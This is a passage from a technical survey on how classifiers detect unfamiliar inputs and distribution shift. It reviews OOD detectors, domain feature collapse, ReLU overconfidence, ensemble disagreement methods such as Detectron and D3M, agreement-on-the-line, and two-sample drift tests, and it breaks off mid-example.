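For the full features of the ImageNet networks, the average length was 3.55 and the average cosine was 0.49, which gives separations of 3.55 and 1.74. Two bell curves of equal width with these separations would have AUROCs of about 0.99 and 0.89, close to the measured values of 0.989 and 0.917.

These results support the claim that developers do not know where to look for the warning signal, but they count against the idea that ImageNet training discards it, because the features contained enough information to recognise each collection almost perfectly. The results also suggest that the gap between a real detector and Li and colleagues' oracle overstates what a better general-purpose detector could gain, since part of the oracle's advantage comes from knowing which collection to expect.

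*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap for text, scanned documents and images. The study measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier with labelled examples could use these changes to recognise unfamiliar inputs, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples closed the gap. For newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, which the network had never seen, the linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.882, while the ordinary detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60.

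Some reported failures have a simpler cause. Balachandran first found an AUROC of 0.326, well below guessing, for a detector meant to flag memos among other documents. But the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference examples of familiar documents also included them, so accepting them was correct. When the network was retrained without memos in its training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

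### Proposed repairs

If a network lacks the right features, developers might change how they train it. One such attempt is outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on selected unusual inputs. Li and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network became better at detecting most collections of new objects, though not handwritten digits. However, its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or newly collected images of the classes it was trained on. They tested only one small network with one set of outliers, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

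Many users would prefer a model that works on slightly different inputs to one that flags them. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, wants correct diagnoses from the scanner's images. Developers often design networks to ignore such changes, and Li and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to use the same network's outputs to detect them. They advise developers to decide whether a model should handle a change or report it.

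Another repair adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. The extra class works if a developer can collect examples similar to the inputs the model will receive, but a self-driving car, for instance, may meet something different each time.

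Adding a feature-based score to an output-based one helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other collections, because neither score can detect a difference that is missing from the features.

A developer could also give up on the classifier and model the familiar data directly, flagging any input with a low probability density. This does not give the needed quantity either. Let p be the density of familiar inputs and q that of unfamiliar ones. Bayes' rule gives

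P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [q(x) / p(x)] × [P(unfamiliar) / P(familiar)],

and a model of familiar data supplies only p(x).

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar and unfamiliar numbers drawn from bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same strangeness score and has an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring larger numbers as stranger raises the AUROC to 0.921. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2, however, that rule's AUROC would be 0.079, while the perfect model's would still be 0.855. Density is thus a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the unfamiliar inputs, though it is not the best choice for any particular kind.

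With real images the results can be much worse. Li and colleagues found that a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, failed badly at detecting textures as unfamiliar, partly because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them. They also tested a density model of ResNet-50's features. Moving the model's covariance matrix towards the identity matrix made it fit the familiar data less well, but steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD images.

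They do accept that pretraining on many classes helps. The training method also affects what a network retains. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that, among 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well they detected unfamiliar ones.

### A proof for training data of one type

Li and colleagues argue mainly from experiments. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a proof that the signal must disappear under certain conditions. "Domain" in their title means a general type of image, such as satellite pictures or microscope slides, rather than the full range of conditions developers built a model for.

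Suppose a hospital trains a classifier only on microscope slides of colon tissue. Because every training image is a slide, recognising that an image is a slide does not help to predict disease. A network that keeps only the information it needs for the diagnosis could discard this, and would then be unable to detect that a photograph of a house is not a slide.

The theorem uses the entropy H(z), which is the average number of bits needed to record z, and the mutual information I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing a saves in recording b. The mutual information is zero if a and b are independent. Yang and colleagues divide an image x into two independent parts: x_y, which determines the label y, and x_d, which shows the type of image. The network turns x into features z. The features are sufficient if they preserve everything in x that helps to predict y, that is, if I(x; y | z)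 = 0.

The theorem assumes that training finds sufficient features that minimise

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where β is a constant. The left-hand term penalises features for keeping information about the image, and the right-hand term rewards them for predicting the label. The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the features hold no information about the type of image. Yang and colleagues call this domain feature collapse.

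A shorter version of their proof takes four steps.

1. The network computes z from x without any randomness, so I(x; z) = H(z).
2. All sufficient features are equally informative about the label, so only H(z) is left to minimise.
3. H(z) cannot be smaller than I(z; y), which for sufficient features equals H(y). The label itself reaches this minimum, since z = y is sufficient.
4. At the minimum H(z) = I(z; y), so the label completely determines z. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so z is independent of x_d too.

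For example, suppose each slide has one of two equally common cell shapes and, independently, one of two equally common shades of stain, and that shape alone determines the disease. The most compressed sufficient features record only the shape, which takes one bit, while recording both shape and shade would take two.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is sound under its assumptions, but ordinary training may not satisfy them. A standard loss function rewards correct labels but does not penalize each extra bit of information that the features retain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may compress only partly. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the texture that identifies an image as a slide may help identify the disease.

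With full compression, the features would contain nothing except the label (step 4), so they would be as useless for detecting a new disease on a slide as for detecting a picture of a house. Training on several types of image would not help much, because the features would reveal the type only as far as the label did. So the theorem alone doesn't explain why a network should be worse at detecting other types of image than at detecting new classes of the same type.

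The theorem also describes only the features of inputs from the training distribution, which does not include pictures of houses. Two networks could compute identical features for every slide but treat a picture of a house differently. One might give it the same features as a healthy slide, while the other gave it features that no slide ever had, which a detector would easily flag. The theorem does not determine which of these networks training will return. This is another case of underspecification, like the greenhouse records, which did not determine what each model would predict after a thermometer broke.

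For partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess one thing from information about another. If half of all inputs are of the familiar type and the features carry I bits about the type, the error rate e of any detector must satisfy

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I.

The error is at least 11% when I = 0.5 and at least 32% when I = 0.1. A low error rate therefore proves that the features carry information about the type, but a high one can also result from a detector that uses informative features badly, as Yang and colleagues concede.

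### Results on narrow datasets

Yang and colleagues trained networks on 11 datasets that each contain mostly one type of image, such as colon slides, satellite pictures or leaves. They left out a third of the classes in each dataset to test detection of new classes of the same type of image. To test detection of other types of image, they used handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, general photographs and chest X-rays. They repeated each experiment five times with different classes left out.

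The table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better) for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one narrow dataset. ReAct is a detector that limits unusually large feature values before computing an energy score. The averages cover ten datasets and exclude a dataset of rocks.

| Detector | Average, new classes | Average, other image types | Colon, new classes | Colon, other image types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
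| Top softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% | 61.0% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% | 39.0% | 61.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Filter, then ReAct | 72.3% | 4.1% | 40.6% | 0.7% |
| Filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

Some of these failures are striking, since a person can easily tell a house number from a colon slide. But on average every detector did better on other types of image than on new classes of the same type, which fits the usual pattern that very different inputs are easier to detect. The reverse happened only in particular cases, such as ReAct and the energy score on colon slides.

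For the colon network, which was trained on medical images, the softmax score's FPR@95 averages 53% over all eight other collections. The paper's abstract gives this average as the result for handwritten digits alone. The detailed results give 38.2% for digits, 3.3% for chest X-rays and 96.1% for textures.

The results also show that the features still contained information about the type of image that the energy score did not use. For a network trained on kidney tissue, the energy score accepted 79.2% of the images of other types, while the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same network, accepted only 3.8%.

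Comparing a network before and after narrow training gives better evidence of a loss. Using features from a small pretrained DINOv2 network, a nearest-neighbour detector accepted an average of 0.9% of images of other types. After Yang and colleagues trained the network on each narrow dataset, the detector accepted 25.4% of them, while its acceptance of new classes fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. Narrow training thus made the features better at separating similar classes but worse at separating types of image. The loss was far from total, though. On colon slides, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance still accepted only 0.3% of images of other types after training.

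Yang and colleagues did not run the same procedure on training data with several types of image, so they cannot show how much of the loss comes from using only one type. Any further training might overwrite some of what a network learned earlier.

### Keeping a second network

The proposed remedy, domain filtering, leaves the pretrained DINOv2 network unchanged and uses it alongside the classifier. For each input, the filter measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training example in DINOv2's features. It rejects the input if this distance is greater than for 99% of the training examples. An ordinary detector then checks the accepted inputs using the classifier's own features.

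On colon slides, adding the filter cut the share of images of other types that ReAct accepted from 61.2% to 0.7%. This is strong evidence that a general network can supply information that a specialised classifier does not use, whether or not the theorem explains why. However, DINOv2 might have done well because it had already been trained on images like those in the tests. To address this, Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, which they believe, like colon slides, were new to DINOv2. Its features alone separated the two types with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

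The filter barely changed the results for new classes of the same type. It would reject a photograph of a house given to a colon classifier, but ReAct would still miss about 41% of the slides showing an unfamiliar kind of tissue. A child's chest X-ray given to a model trained on adults would probably pass the filter too, because it is the right type of image. The filter also rejects about 1% of ordinary inputs by design.

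Unusual training examples can make the filter much less effective. The rock dataset includes a picture of a marble countertop, and outliers like this pushed the threshold so high that the filter with a nearest-neighbour detector accepted 52.5% of images of other types. Setting the threshold to pass 98% of the training examples instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9% but caused more false alarms.

### High confidence far from the data

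A network can also turn strangeness into confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for ReLU networks, a common design whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α, the result eventually stays in one region, where the scores are

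f(αx) = αVx + a.

V and a are fixed within the region, so the gap between the scores for two classes grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score gap of 1, which the softmax turns into 73% confidence. If the constant is negligible, multiplying the input by 5 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, although the new input may be far from any training data. Hein and colleagues show that the confidence approaches 100% as α grows for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have the same row in V.

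Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays this. However, the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. As Hein and colleagues point out, it therefore does not apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. It is more relevant to measurements without a fixed maximum, such as a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit.

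Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each score is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. Far from the data, all the scores are close to zero, so the softmax gives every class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

As a practical remedy for images, the researchers trained networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on random noise, which made up half of each training batch. The networks were still overconfident about slightly altered noise, so they added a step that searches near each noise image for the version the network classifies most confidently and trains on that instead. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

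A network can keep the warning signal even as its confidence grows. When an input grows, its features usually grow too, which increases its Mahalanobis distance, so a detector based on that distance would flag it. The energy score would normally rise too, but that would make the input look more familiar, as it did for the close-up aeroplane.

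## The view that disagreement between equally good models is the signal

When one network's scores look normal on a strange input, a second network trained on the same data may still give a different answer. The four greenhouse models agreed on every record but gave very different predictions once a thermometer broke. An owner who ran all four would have known from the spread that the records did not determine the answer. On this view, the disagreement that underspecification allows serves as the warning, as long as someone keeps several models and they differ on the strange inputs.

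### Deep ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

To build a deep ensemble, developers separately train several networks of the same design from different random initial weights, then average their predicted probabilities. Developers already used ensembles to improve accuracy when *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them as a way to estimate uncertainty. The usual alternative was Bayesian methods, which compute a probability distribution over the weights.

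With several networks one can split the uncertainty about an answer into two parts. Li and colleagues give the formula

H(E[p(y | x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ).

Θ is a network drawn at random from the ensemble, and H is the entropy in bits. The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, for example when a photograph is blurred. The last term, the epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the prediction depends on the choice of network.

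The table applies the formula to two networks that classify cats and dogs.

| Picture | Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Aeroplane, networks differ | 99%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Aeroplane, networks agree | 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The epistemic term distinguishes the blurred pet from the aeroplane in the first two rows, although the averaged probability is 50% for both. In the last row, both networks happen to use the same cues, so the epistemic term gives no warning.

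### Why ordinary ensembles agree too often

Models trained from different random initial weights may still rely on the same cues. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) argue in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that ordinary training tends to make every member of an ensemble use the most salient features that predict the label.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) tested networks on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures matched the label, so a network could use any of them. The researchers then made one picture informative at a time and randomised the others. Ordinary networks scored over 99% when the digit was informative and about 50%, no better than guessing, in the other three cases. They had learned to use a few pixels of the digit. An ensemble of these networks would therefore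 agree on the class indicated by the digit, even if the other three pictures all indicated the other class.

One remedy is to penalise models for relying on the same features. A model's input gradient lists how much its output changes when each input changes slightly. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained sets of models with a penalty on gradients that point the same way. For a greenhouse model, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, it is 0.5 for the models (2, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 for (2, 0) and (0, 2). It therefore favours a pair in which each model uses a different thermometer.

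With images, networks can satisfy such a penalty by relying on different isolated pixels, which is useless. The 2022 method therefore adds a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. Ordinary training gave 62.5% accuracy on the collages. With eight networks trained by the new method and the best one chosen for each test, accuracy averaged 76.2%. It rose to 84.8% after further training in which each network was given only the parts of the images it relied on most. Networks trained directly for each test reached 85.5%.

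Teney and colleagues also tried this on Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals. They kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer. Ordinary retraining with new seeds gave almost the same accuracy at the new hospital each time. With the penalties, some models were more accurate than this and others less, and the best reached 81.6%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Held-out accuracy did not show which model was best, but it could be identified using labels for 1% of the new hospital's images, because accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the whole set.

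### Finding the open question, then answering it

Lee, Yao and Finn use unlabelled data from the new source to decide where models should differ. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would be perfect on these photographs but disagree about a cow in the desert.

The DivDis method trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must predict the training labels correctly. The training loss also penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions on the new, unlabelled photographs. An optional third term keeps each head from predicting the same label for every photograph.

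Rewarding disagreement directly would not work as well, because a head could use the same feature as another head and give the opposite answers. Suppose each of two heads answers "cow" half the time. If they always agree or always disagree, their mutual information is one bit, because each answer determines the other. It is zero only when their answers are independent, as they would be if one head used the animal, the other used the background, and the two varied independently in the new photographs.

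DivDis then asks a person to label the photographs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that labels the most correctly. In tests where the misleading cue matched the label perfectly throughout the training data, DivDis with four such labels outperformed two other methods that used 128. Lee and colleagues point out that the heads will not differ usefully if only one function fits the training data. That limitation makes a detector possible, because how easily one can find a model that disagrees then indicates how much the training data left undetermined.

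### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test on this idea, called Detectron. It starts from a deployed classifier f and a small batch of new inputs without labels. It trains another classifier g to keep predicting the training labels while contradicting f on the batch. Apart from a constant, the loss is

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over the training examples + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) over the new inputs.

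With two classes, ℓ̃ is the ordinary loss with f's answer flipped. With more than two, ℓ̃ is lowest when g spreads its probability evenly over every class except f's. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(number of new inputs + 1). For a batch of 50, contradicting f on every input counts for at most 50/51, which is less than getting one more training example right, so agreement on familiar data takes priority.

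Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with f. It then measures the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with f. A flexible network can learn to disagree with f on some familiar inputs too, so Detectron also runs the whole procedure 100 times on unseen batches from the training source. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is higher than in 95% of those runs.

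Ginsberg and colleagues found that classifiers trained for too long eventually contradict f on nearly every input, familiar or not, so disagreement no longer distinguishes the two. They also warn that Detectron may miss harmful changes when the class of functions is itself underspecified. This could happen, for example, if the class is so flexible that, for any small batch, it contains an accurate model that contradicts f on that batch. Disagreement is a useful signal only when the training data leave the answer open on unfamiliar inputs but not on familiar ones.

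### D3M step by step

Detectron needs the original training data and a round of training for every batch, which a hospital may be unable to provide. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which does the computationally intensive work beforehand.

In the training stage, developers fit a network whose last layer is Bayesian. For each input, it produces a normal distribution for every logit, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. The base prediction ȳ is the class with the highest softmax probability after averaging over these distributions.

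The calibration stage uses held-out familiar data. The program draws a batch of m inputs and, for each input, samples 5,000 sets of logits. It divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, applies the softmax, and picks a class at random according to the resulting probabilities. This gives 5,000 alternative lists of answers for the batch. For the k-th list, the disagreement rate is

d(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(k) ≠ ȳᵢ],

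and the program records the largest of the 5,000 rates. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.

Once the model is in use, the program computes the same maximum for each new batch and compares it with a high quantile of the stored values. Suppose a hospital uses batches of 100 patients and accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%. The maximum was below 12% in 900 of the 1,000 calibration batches, so the threshold is 12%. In this week's batch, the most contrary list differs from the base predictions for 19 patients, or 19%, so D3M raises an alarm. A 10% rate may be too high for frequent checks, because a hospital that tested one batch a day would get about 36 false alarms in a year when its patients did not change.

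The practical version of D3M picks classes at random because lists sampled from the last layer alone mostly matched the base predictions, and Nguyen and colleagues wanted more variety. At a temperature of 1, which they used everywhere except on the tissue images, a randomly picked class differs from the base prediction with probability 1 − p, where p is the base model's own averaged probability for its answer. An aeroplane labelled "cat, 99.3%" would produce a disagreement in only 0.7% of the lists. The method therefore comes close to monitoring the model's average confidence over a batch, and it can miss confident errors in the same way.

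### What an alarm implies

Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the test that searches all the near-optimal models. ε_p is the largest disagreement with f that any of these models reaches on familiar data, and ε_q is the largest on new data. The test checks whether ε_q is greater than ε_p. If f has become less accurate but ε_q is no larger than ε_p, the test detects the problem hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however large the batch. This failure is less likely when f is more accurate, because that limits how much the near-optimal models can disagree on familiar inputs.

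If the correct rule has not changed and the model class contains it, the correct rule is one of the near-optimal models. It disagrees with f wherever f is wrong, so any loss of accuracy must produce disagreement. But models can also disagree when f is right. A greenhouse owner who happens to use the correct weights (2, 0) would still see the other models disagree.

Nguyen and colleagues state a condition under which disagreement would imply lower accuracy, but no change of source can meet it. The disagreement between two models must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error on familiar data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event differs between the two sources. The models disagreeing is itself an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ. An alarm therefore shows at most that the training data did not determine the answer. Finding out whether f is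 wrong still requires some correct answers.

### Detection rates

The table gives the share of batches from a new source that each method flagged. The sources are CIFAR-10.1 (the newly collected imitation of CIFAR-10's test set), a new hospital in Camelyon17, and heart-disease records from new hospitals. Models are known to be less accurate on all three. "Ensemble entropy" is the total uncertainty of an ordinary ensemble.

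| New source | Batch size | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble entropy | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 68% | 83% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 14% | 97% | 89% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 13% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 64% | 82% | 69% |

Seeking disagreement helped most on Camelyon17. With batches of ten images, Detectron flagged 97% of batches, while an ordinary ensemble flagged 14% at best. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) used Detectron in its experiments because the method needs little tuning and does best with fewer than 100 examples. On the other two sources, the gains were smaller, and a version of Detectron that uses entropy generally did better than the one shown, flagging 100% of batches of 50 heart records.

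D3M flagged at least 99% of batches from all three sources when the batches contained 200 examples. The table makes D3M look better than it is, though. D3M ran at a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the figures for rival methods in the D3M paper are the same as those of Ginsberg and colleagues, who allowed 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for high detection on the changed data, which a developer waiting for an unknown change could not do. They counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on familiar data stayed below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. Even then, the results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at a batch size of 50.

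The same researchers tested D3M on records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using data from before the second half of 2017, and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, even during the pandemic, and D3M raised few alarms. This matters because people soon ignore a monitor that flags every change in the patients.

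They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included patients over 85. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. D3M detected the change about as well as the best competing method, and all the competing methods detected it too. The test was easy because 7.8% of the older group died within 14 days, compared with 0.8% of the younger group. The paper shows the hospital results in charts, without exact rates.

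### Agreement on the line

Disagreement may also indicate how many errors to expect. Retrained image classifiers disagreed far more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and their disagreement rose roughly in line with their errors. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 changes of data source. For each pair of networks, it measured agreement on held-out data and on the new data, where agreement is the share of inputs on which both give the same answer. Measuring agreement on the new data doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

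They found that when accuracy on the new source is linearly related to held-out accuracy, agreement between models on the new source is also linearly related to their held-out agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The linear relationship for agreement is absent when the one for accuracy is.

This gives a way to estimate accuracy without labels. For CIFAR-10.1 the agreement line, on the probit scale, is

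new = 0.857 × old − 0.205.

A network with 95% held-out accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.205, an accuracy of 88.6%. The true accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%. Across the datasets where the pattern holds, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two percentage points.

A developer can also check whether the agreement points lie on a line before trusting the estimate. On Camelyon17, both lines fitted poorly, with the agreement line explaining only 23% of the variation and the accuracy line 26%. The check is less exact in cases like CIFAR-10.2, another imitation of CIFAR-10, where both lines fitted almost perfectly but had clearly different slopes, 0.839 and 0.768.

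The accuracy and agreement lines matched only for neural networks. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older methods fell on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement followed a different line. Baek and colleagues say there is no obvious reason to expect the match, so it is an observed regularity that may not hold the next time the data source changes.

### When every good model uses the same cue

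A structural failure is the hardest case for this view. One example is the skin-lesion model that weighs the visible outline against the doctor's ink. At the first hospital, the lowest possible error was 0.20, at a weight of 0.8 on the ink. If any model with an error of up to 0.21 counts as near-optimal, the weight must lie between about 0.71 and 0.89. At the second hospital, where doctors draw the ink carelessly, all these models have errors between 2.1 and 3.2, at least ten times their error on the held-out test.

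The predictions of any two of these models differ by the difference in their weights times the gap between the ink and outline measurements. For the two most extreme models, the mean squared difference rises fourfold, from 0.04 at the first hospital to 0.16 at the second. A test like Detectron's, which compares the two figures, might detect the rise, but it would not show how large the errors are. Someone who saw only the second figure would conclude that the models nearly agree and must be about right.

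Even that signal appears only if the models differ in how much they use the cue. Suppose every accurate model diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. They will all miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no tube yet. If a model that relies on the lung's appearance would fit the training data equally well, a method that seeks disagreement can find it, as the experiments with collages suggest. But if the tube predicts the label better than anything visible in the lung, such a model is less accurate on familiar data, and the requirement to stay near-optimal excludes it. Loosening the requirement would admit it, but would also admit many bad models.

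### Does the warning fade as familiar data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it the wrong measure of how unfamiliar an input is. With unlimited data from its training distribution, a Bayesian model would have no uncertainty about its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones such as aeroplanes.

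They demonstrated this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, whose features they kept fixed while fitting a Bayesian last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, the range of plausible weights narrowed and the model became worse at detecting objects outside those three classes, until it performed almost like a single ordinary network.

The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine the weights, but under underspecification they may not. Suppose the greenhouse owner starts out unsure of each weight, with an independent standard deviation of 1. Records from thermometers that always agree determine the sum of the weights more and more precisely but contain no information about their difference. However many records there are, the standard deviation of the first weight stays at or above √0.5, or about 0.71. If the first thermometer reads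 20 and the broken one reads 0, the prediction has a standard deviation of at least 14 litres.

Training models to disagree with the deployed model can give a clearer signal as the data grow. With more familiar examples, it becomes harder for a model to contradict the deployed one on familiar inputs without losing accuracy, so less disagreement is enough to raise an alarm. On inputs where the data don't determine the answer, equally accurate models can still contradict the deployed one. An ordinary ensemble may miss these models, because training from random initial weights doesn't necessarily produce them.

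The search must also be able to change whichever part of the network prevents disagreement. Li and colleagues' small network produced nearly the same features for dogs and cats. If only the last layer can vary, a model that classifies dogs differently from the original will also classify cats differently, and so fail the accuracy requirement. D3M varies only the last layer, so it probably shares this weakness. Detectron can retrain the earlier layers and might find a model that separates the two animals.

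### Reconciling the models

Someone who has to decide about a loan or parole may see disagreement between equally good models as a defect to remove. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) take 25 accurate models and repeatedly pick pairs that disagree most on labelled validation data. Where the two disagree in one direction, the method finds which model predicts the labels worse and shifts its probabilities towards the labels and the average of all the models. It keeps the shift only if the error falls, and then applies it to any test case on which the two models disagree in that direction.

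On four datasets about income, rearrest, moving house and travel time, this cut the rate of disagreement by 91% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. Every test case came from the same source as the training data, so the results do not cover disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

Reconciliation would not change the greenhouse models, because they never disagree on the old records, so they would still disagree about a broken thermometer. But suppose that two models give probabilities of 70% and 40% for a group of validation cases, and that 40% is right. Reconciliation may lower the first model's probability for that group by up to 30 points. If the same two models later give 70% and 40% for patients from a new hospital, for an unrelated reason, the shift applies again. The models then agree, although nobody has checked any answers from that hospital.

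Haghighat and colleagues also suggest distilling the reconciled predictions into one interpretable model, which leaves no other model to compare it with. A hospital could use that model for its decisions and keep running the original, unreconciled models as a monitor.

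## How much unlabelled data can say about accuracy

Like most monitors, one that compares several models works without the correct answers. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes this as normal just after new inputs arrive. The answers can take months. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a lender, who learns of a default long after granting the loan, and a subscription service, which knows that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity.

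With enough new unlabelled inputs, the people running a model can usually tell whether its inputs have changed, but they cannot tell whether it has become less accurate without making an assumption that the inputs do not confirm.

### Testing whether the inputs changed

An OOD detector evaluates one input at a time, while a two-sample test compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones. The test can therefore detect a change even when each input looks ordinary, as when a batch of handwritten digits is all zeros.

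For a single measurement such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value z, it compares the share of old cases below z, F_old(z), with the share of new cases below z, F_new(z), and takes the largest gap:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

If half of last year's patients were under 60 but only 30% of this month's are, Z is at least 0.2. With 100 patients in each batch, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the test would raise an alarm.

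An image contains thousands of pixel values, and testing each one separately for change works poorly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to fewer values before testing. The best method used the classifier's own softmax outputs, with one test per class and a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Across ten kinds of artificial change to digits and small colour photographs, it detected 19% of changes from 10 new images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones did worse, detecting 21% of changes from 100 images and 67% from 10,000. Faint noise was hard to detect with any number of images.

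Some of the alarms were for harmless changes. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed the same objects from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. Rabanser and colleagues also got an alarm when they compared the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which researchers treat as coming from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

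Such alarms become more common as data accumulate, because the smallest gap that counts as significant shrinks. It is about 0.19 for batches of 100, 0.019 for batches of 10,000 and 0.002 for batches of a million. A large online service will therefore find a significant change almost every time it runs the test. The test measures how sure one can be that two sources differ, which has little to do with whether the model depends on the difference. The test can also miss a serious problem, because the correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same. Leest and colleagues note that engineers rely on measures of input drift even though these correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

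### Why accuracy needs an assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on any method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data. Suppose we know everything about the old source, including the correct answers, and everything about the inputs from the new source. Proposition 1 states that we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new source if and only if this knowledge, together with our assumptions about how the sources differ, leaves only one possible relation between inputs and answers in the new source.

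For example, suppose a clinic uses one yes/no feature, x, to predict an infection, and predicts "infected" whenever x is "yes". In the old data, half the patients are infected, and x is "yes" for 90% of the infected and 30% of the others. The accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%. Later, x is "yes" for 84% of new patients.

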